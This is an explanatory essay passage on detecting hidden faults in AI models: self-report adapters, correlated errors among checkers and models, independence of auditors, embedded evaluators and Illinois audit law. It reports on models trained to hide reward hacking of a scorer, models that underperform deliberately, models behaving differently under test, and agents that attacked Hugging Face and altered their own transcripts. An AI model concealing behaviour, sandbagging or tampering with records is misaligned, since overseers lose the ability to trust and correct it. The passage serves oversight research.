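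The adapter worked on some models that had learned to conceal their behaviour. In a test with 56 such models, an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it could question the adapted models, and 53% of the time with the next best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and one right guess counted as a success, so an engineer would still have to find out which guess was right.

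Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 biased behaviours, up from two without it. It never mentioned the aim they shared, which was to get high scores. An engineer could have corrected the 16 behaviours one by one and left their common cause in place.

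The adapter also produced many false reports. Models that lacked the habits in its training set tended to claim some of them anyway. Two models had been trained to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly. With the adapter, 33% of their answers described something of the kind, compared with 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't do this. If one model in five had this fault, a single such answer would raise the chance that a model had it from 20% to about 34%, which would justify further testing but not a diagnosis.

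Even so, the adapter seems to draw on information the models already contain. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to a smaller model's activations more than doubled its rate of correct reports. Similarly, a single vector greatly improved Gemma's detection of injected concepts. In both cases, a small change led the model to report information it normally left out, which suggests that some of its failures to report were not due to missing information.

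An adapter trained on other models' habits may not work well on the model an engineer wants to check. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried Shenoy and colleagues' method on models with two similar habits: inserting French phrases into English answers and switching to French altogether. The method produced a correct report for every question about the first habit but for none about the second, where it nearly always described a habit the model didn't have.

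Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model they examine. They record the model's activations on its fine-tuning examples and on ordinary requests, and take the difference as a sign of what it has learned. Then they train the adapter to maintain that difference while the model answers general questions about itself, so that it doesn't give its usual answer that it is a helpful assistant.

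They compared the methods on seven models with a hidden behaviour and one without. They collected five answers to each question and counted a success if any was right. Their method succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the general adapter. It also reduced the share of answers describing a behaviour the model didn't have from 59% to 29%.

The reports seemed to reflect both what the model had learned and what was in its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński examined one model at five stages as it learned to switch to French. While it still switched unreliably, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report, even though the same training examples were available to the adapter. Once the switching habit was strong, more than half of the questions produced one.

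This method suits an engineer checking a known set of training data, but an outsider without the data can't use it. Its questions are also worded as if the model has something to report. During the adapter's training, the model practises continuing replies that begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual". This may help to bring out a hidden habit, but it prepares the model poorly for reporting reliably that it has none.

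These experiments all asked about behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model, or about side effects of training chosen to produce them. Developers also need to know about accidents, such as a model becoming less likely to refuse dangerous requests after a company trains it on ordinary customer-service conversations. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and used 1,523 test requests to measure whether each had become safer or riskier than its original in 13 categories, such as violence and computer crime. They then trained adapters to report these changes.

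Yoshida and colleagues' own adapter receives the original model's activations and the changes from fine-tuning as separate inputs, and it generally did better than the standard kind. Both adapters could also report on models and categories absent from the adapters' training. They suggest using such reports as a first check that takes few resources, before full safety testing.

### When the original model is also faulty

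Engineers train these adapters to describe how a model differs from an earlier version or from its own normal activity. If the fault is already present in that baseline, the difference may not include it.

Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two faults, one of which was giving falsely optimistic feedback to a particular group of people. When they added the faults after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of answers reported them. When they trained a new adapter on models that all had the fault already, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The new adapter still helped, since the models admitted neither fault without it, but it was also likely to report habits that the original model didn't have.

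Kutsyk and Zieliński had a similar problem with a model trained to answer questions about numbers with the former German names of cities. The model had started bringing up German nationalism more generally, and signs of this appeared in its activations even when it read ordinary requests. Subtracting those activations removed part of the evidence they sought. They solved the problem by taking the activations for ordinary requests from the model before fine-tuning. If the fault came from the model's original training, an engineer might have no earlier version without it.

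Yoshida and colleagues' adapter treats a fault shared by the original and fine-tuned models as no change. If a model gave dangerous advice about chemicals before fine-tuning and still does, the adapter could accurately report that the model's safety in that category had stayed the same. The researchers' analysis also suggests that the original model's weights contribute most to the final judgement of whether a model has become safer or riskier. If those weights are faulty, the judgement may be wrong.

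The training that teaches a model to report its faults can also be faulty. In one comparison by Shenoy and colleagues, including many harmless models in an adapter's training reduced correct reports of harmful traits from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that these examples biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues calculate changes in safety from answers scored by another language model. If that model misses some kind of harm, their adapter will learn to miss it too.

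Confession training has the same weakness. If the people or programs marking the confessions don't recognise a kind of cheating, they may reward a model for saying that it has done nothing wrong.

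## Outside observers and the independence of their errors

People who can't recognise a certain kind of cheating can't check a model for it, even though they stand outside the model. Similarly, a friend who has drunk as much as a driver may well agree that the driver is fit to drive, because alcohol has affected the friend's judgement too. The driver's own breathalyser is a better check because alcohol doesn't impair it.

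A check is independent when its errors don't have the same causes as the fault it is meant to detect. Outsiders are often more independent than insiders, but an outsider's errors can have the same causes as the fault, and part of the system itself can be unaffected by those causes.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a factory has 200 faults, and its staff and an outside inspector each miss 30% of them. The number that both miss depends on the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. If each misses a share m and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, which is 39 faults.

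| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Faults that both miss | Extra faults the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 18 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 39 | 21 |
| 1 | 30% | 60 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the inspector finds only half as many extra faults as an independent inspector would. An independent inspector who missed 65% of faults would be just as useful, since the share of faults missed by both inspectors would also be 19.5% (0.3 × 0.65). The factory might therefore do better with a less skilled inspector who had learned the job somewhere else.

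Hiring more inspectors with the same training may hardly help. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because none of them can see about 17.6% of the faults, and each misses 15% of the rest at random. A third inspector would lower the share that everyone misses from 19.5% to 17.9%, and adding more could not lower it below 17.6%. Each additional inspector would also add false alarms.

### Programs that failed together

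Engineers have tried to make critical software safer by asking separate teams to write the same program and using the majority answer. The calculations that support this method assume that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more and compared their answers with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests.

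Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 shared failures.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the work, and the shared faults appeared at both universities, so the students had apparently found the same things difficult. Testing may also have removed individual slips and left the misunderstandings that several people shared.

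The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers who wrote it had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

It is also hard to show that two very reliable programs fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no feasible experiment can establish this for the most demanding uses. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs, so an engineer would need several hundred million runs to check.

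When two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement is more informative than agreement. Swedish railway engineers used this in the Gothenburg area, where two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red if the programs' results differed.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

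Models from different companies can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong, so replacing a weak checker with a strong one may make its errors less independent.

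The measured rate of shared errors depends on which questions researchers count. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, including ten that both get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to eight of those ten. They agree on 80% of the questions that both get wrong, but on only 27% of those that at least one gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of measure, which also reflects how often the models fail on the same questions. If one of these models checked the other's answers, it would disagree with 12 of the 20 wrong ones and agree with eight.

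Two models can choose the same wrong answer by chance or because the question is flawed. If they guess at random among three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on difficult science questions, but there were only 12 such questions and the result was not statistically significant. The paper also notes that some questions may have been flawed. If the official answer is wrong, models that agree on a different one may be right.

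Shared errors are a particular concern when a model reviews the actions of its own copies, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor can also measure a fault accurately and then hide it to please the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

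Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, their reports were more truthful, and far fewer plants falsely passed. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

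### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The heads of six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

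More than 100 researchers and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have the same access as the company's senior risk staff.

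Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, doesn't meet the first of these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. As in Gujarat before the experiment, the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat part of Accenture's work, though it doesn't show that Accenture will misreport anything.

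Other evaluators have different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two of the arrangements at Anthropic. The research group Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms for another research group, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

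| Evaluator and company | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
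| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months with selected models, training records and staff | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. An unpaid evaluator may still judge a company leniently in the hope of being invited back.

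The evaluators at OpenAI also can't read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. This makes it harder for employees to mention a problem that nobody thought to include in the plan. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments at OpenAI examines whether the company follows its own safety rules.

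Readers can judge an evaluation better if they know its limits. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the evaluation's limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

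### What the Illinois law requires

These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) makes outside audits compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers of advanced AI must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

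The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the Act bars payment that depends on the result and financial interests between the two. This removes an obvious incentive to misreport, but an auditor may still want to be rehired. Gujarat's reform went further and stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

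No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, though developers must keep them (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and the safety framework it had to write for itself. If that framework allows a danger, as NASA's rules came to allow damaged O-rings, the developer can pass an honest audit while the danger remains.

### Who checks the checker?

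A fallible check can be useful before anyone has proved it sound, so checkers do not need an endless series of further checkers. If their errors are independent, three checks that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 2.7%, and a fourth would reduce that to 0.8%. At some point, the remaining faults no longer justify the effort of another check. Checkers can also test one another, as 2t + 1 computer units can when no more than t are faulty and each has enough testers.

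A second checker does not have to repeat all of the first one's work. Suppose an auditor falsifies 20 reports a year, and an inspector re-measures one report in ten, chosen at random and without warning. The inspector has about an 88% chance of picking at least one false report.

Sometimes a fault in the checker wouldn't change the conclusion. Knight and Leveson used their gold program to detect errors in the other 27, and they accepted that all 28 might share an unnoticed fault. But such a fault would have meant even more shared failures than they counted, so their case against independence didn't depend on ruling it out.

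A chain of checks can't find a fault that affects every check in it. Adding more checks of the same kind won't help, but a different kind might.

### Checks that need no sound judgement at the time

A person can prepare some checks while he is well and use them later without judging his own condition. A driver might record his reaction times on several sober days and agree with his friends that he will hand over his keys if he later tests slower than a set limit. He then doesn't need to remember how being sober feels. Such a record would be especially useful to someone whose idea of normal has shifted after weeks of too little sleep.

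Somebody has to make the record before any sign of trouble, and make a new one as people age or machines change. They also have to store it where the fault can't affect it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had altered parts of their own transcripts. A record can't reveal a fault that was already present when it was made, such as one that a fine-tuned model shares with the model it was tuned from.

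Rules can also set limits in advance. Under general United States flying rules, pilots must use oxygen whenever the cabin altitude is above 14,000 feet, and after 30 minutes if it is above 12,500 feet. American lorry drivers carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours after ten hours off duty. Pilots only need to read an altimeter and a clock to follow the oxygen rule, whereas hypoxia training requires them to notice a symptom.

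A fixed limit doesn't account for differences between people. A pilot who is thinking clearly at 14,100 feet must still put on a mask, and one with a lung disease may be impaired at 10,000. The driving limit requires ten hours off, but it can't ensure that a driver sleeps well during them. A driver who slept badly may be dangerous in the second hour of his shift, so following the rule doesn't prove that he is fit to drive. A limit also stops protecting people if a manager can relax it whenever it delays a launch, because their safety then depends on his judgement again.

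Tests with known answers can catch a fault that nobody feels. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to pass 200 of them, but that was too few to find rare faults. One fault caused 607 failures in the later million tests. If the first 200 tests were similar, the fault had about an 89% chance of causing no failures in them. A 95% chance of catching it would have taken about 4,900 tests. Even the worst program, which failed 9,656 times in a million, had a 14% chance of passing all 200.

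The test is also limited to questions whose answers someone already knows. Results may not carry over to other situations, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR about tests of AI models. The subject may also behave differently if it recognises the test, as Apollo and OpenAI have found in language models. A medical laboratory can reduce this problem by mixing samples of known content with patients' samples, so that technicians treat them all alike. It then has to pay for the extra samples and keep their identity secret from the technicians.
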